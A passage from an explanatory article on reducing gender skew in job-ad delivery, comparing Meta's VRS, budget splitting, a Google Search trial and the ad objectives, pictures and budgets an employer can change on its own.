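A balanced baseline can cause the opposite problem. In the earlier lorry example, equal numbers of men and women were eligible to see the ad, but men held 80% of the licences. VRS would push the audience towards half women, although many of those women could not take the job. Meta acknowledges that its baseline ignores differences in interest, and asks whether more balanced delivery might displace ads for jobs that people want more. For example, a woman looking for nursing work could be shown a mechanic ad in place of a nursing ad, though this is less of a concern if the mechanic ad replaces one for shoes.

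### Separate budgets for men and women

Budget splitting is easier to understand than VRS. An advertiser buys one campaign for men and another for women, and decides how much to spend on each. The platform can still favour some men over other men, but it can't move the women's budget to men, even if men are cheaper to reach or more likely to click.

Imana and colleagues compared this method with VRS, again in 36 tests. They divided $20 equally among four campaigns, for white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and spent another $20 on a single campaign with VRS. In most comparisons, the four campaigns reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. This suggests that the extra cost of VRS comes at least partly from how Meta built it.

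Spending equal amounts on ads to men and women does not guarantee equal audiences. Suppose it costs $10 to reach 1,000 men and $12.50 to reach 1,000 women. Spending $50 on each group would reach 5,000 men and 4,000 women. To reach equal numbers with the same $100, an employer would have to spend about $44 on men and $56 on women, which would reach about 4,440 of each. The employer therefore needs to check prices and adjust the budgets as the ads run.

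Employers in the United States generally can't correct the skew by running separate, equal campaigns for men and women, because the large platforms ban gender targeting for job ads. A platform can't easily tell whether an employer running a campaign for men is also paying for an equal one for women. A rule against exclusion can therefore also block a correction, as Lambrecht and Tucker found with their STEM ad.

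Imana and colleagues propose that Meta split the budget itself, since it already has tools that divide budgets automatically. The employer would place one ad open to everyone, and Meta would set aside part of the money for each gender. This would prevent an employer from quietly dropping the women's campaign, but Meta would be openly using gender to decide how to spend the money. Meta notes that researchers see good reasons to use demographic data for such corrections, but that the law may not allow it.

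### A trial on Google Search

The state agency in *Into the Unknown* was advertising support for small businesses, and the limits on gender targeting did not apply to it. The agency wanted men and women to each receive half of the ad impressions. One of its campaigns aimed for clicks and the other for conversions, which here meant following a further link on the agency's website.

Advertisers on Google can't target users of unknown gender alone, so separate campaigns for men and women would miss them. The researchers cite evidence that these users are more likely to be poor or non-binary, so excluding them would be a serious drawback for a public service.

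They solved this by alternating two arrangements over six weeks in early 2025. In the first, one campaign targeted women and the other targeted men and users of unknown gender. The second arrangement swapped men and women. The two campaigns in each arrangement had equal budgets, and they did not bid against each other because they had no users in common.

The table gives men's share of the showings to users with a gender label. The last two columns separate the campaigns that included users of unknown gender from those that did not.

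| Campaign's aim | Before the split | Split, with unknown users | Split, without unknown users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 55.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Conversions | 48.6% | 49.4% | 52.6% |

In the campaigns that aimed for clicks, targeting only men or only women clearly reduced the skew. Including unknown users changed it by only 0.3 percentage points. *Into the Unknown* presents this as a reduction, but it is well within the margin of error, so the data are also consistent with no effect. At the scale of the original campaign, that change would mean about 400 more showings to women, compared with over 4,000 without unknown users.

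Before the split, the campaign that aimed for conversions was only slightly skewed towards women. Splitting the budget equally brought it closer to even when unknown users were included, though this change was also within the margin of error. When they were left out, the split skewed it towards men. Equal budgets tend to skew delivery towards men when women cost more to reach. In the campaigns that aimed for clicks and left out unknown users, showing the ad to a woman cost about 10% more than showing it to a man, so showing it equally often to both would have required spending about 52% of the budget on women.

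The cost per showing was lowest before the split, higher in the campaigns that included unknown users, and highest in those that excluded them. This is consistent with the finding that splitting was cheaper than VRS on Facebook, because the comparison here is with ordinary delivery. The trial compared six weeks in winter with 31 weeks of the previous year, so changes in competition or in what people searched for could explain some of the difference in both skew and cost.

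Users of unknown gender add more uncertainty. In simulations where 58% of them were men, the skew towards men was larger than when measured on labelled users alone.

### What an employer can do alone

Most employers can choose an ad's objective, picture and budget, but they can't change the auction or split a budget by gender. The table compares the steps open to them with the larger corrections.

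| Correction | Source of skew it addresses | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| VRS | Any source in delivery, but not in targeting | Fewer people reached; weaker on small ads |
| Auction constraint | Any source in delivery, if the platform can estimate gender | Less valuable ads win some auctions |
| Budget splitting | Predictions and prices that differ between men and women | Usually unavailable for US job ads |
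| Reach objective | Predictions of who will click or apply | Probably fewer applications per dollar |
| Neutral picture | Gender signals in the image | Wording, link and employer still give signals |
| Larger budget | Low bids and competition for women | More money |

The reach objective is the most direct response to a skew caused by predicted engagement. In the 2021 paired-ad audit, it narrowed the gender gaps on Facebook for all three kinds of job but did not remove them. An employer that switches to it will probably show the ad to more people with no interest in the job. If the employer wants applications, it could run part of the budget for reach and the rest for applications, then compare the two parts by the gender of their viewers and the cost per suitable applicant.

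The right objective depends on how people respond to the particular ad. In the Google trial's original campaigns, optimising for conversions produced an audience split almost evenly between men and women, while optimising for clicks skewed it towards men. Changing the objective reduced the skew more than splitting the budget did, and it didn't require separate campaigns. But optimising for conversions will skew delivery towards men if men are more likely to complete the action.

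Using a neutral picture removes a proxy for gender from the ad itself. On Facebook in 2019, replacing the bodybuilding and cosmetics images with blank ones removed most of the skew. The benefit is probably smaller for job ads, because those in the 2021 audit used logos and office pictures and their delivery still followed the gender makeup of the existing workforce. An employer can easily replace a picture of an engine with its logo, but the platform can still identify the job from the text and the linked page. Making the ad vague enough to prevent this would also make it less useful to job seekers.

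A larger budget helps most when the ad has been winning only the cheapest auctions. In the garage example, raising the bid from $2 to $2.50 per click makes the audience's gender split much more even. Nobody loses the chance to see the ad, but the garage pays for over 800 more showings, and women are still slightly under-represented.

Limits on bids can undo this benefit. *Into the Unknown* points out that Google's advertising grants for non-profits cap bids at $2 per click, and recommends removing the cap because it may keep ads from groups that cost more to reach. An employer that sets its own bid cap runs the same risk. If its ads are seen mostly by men and its budget is going unspent, raising the cap may be a better first step than adding money.
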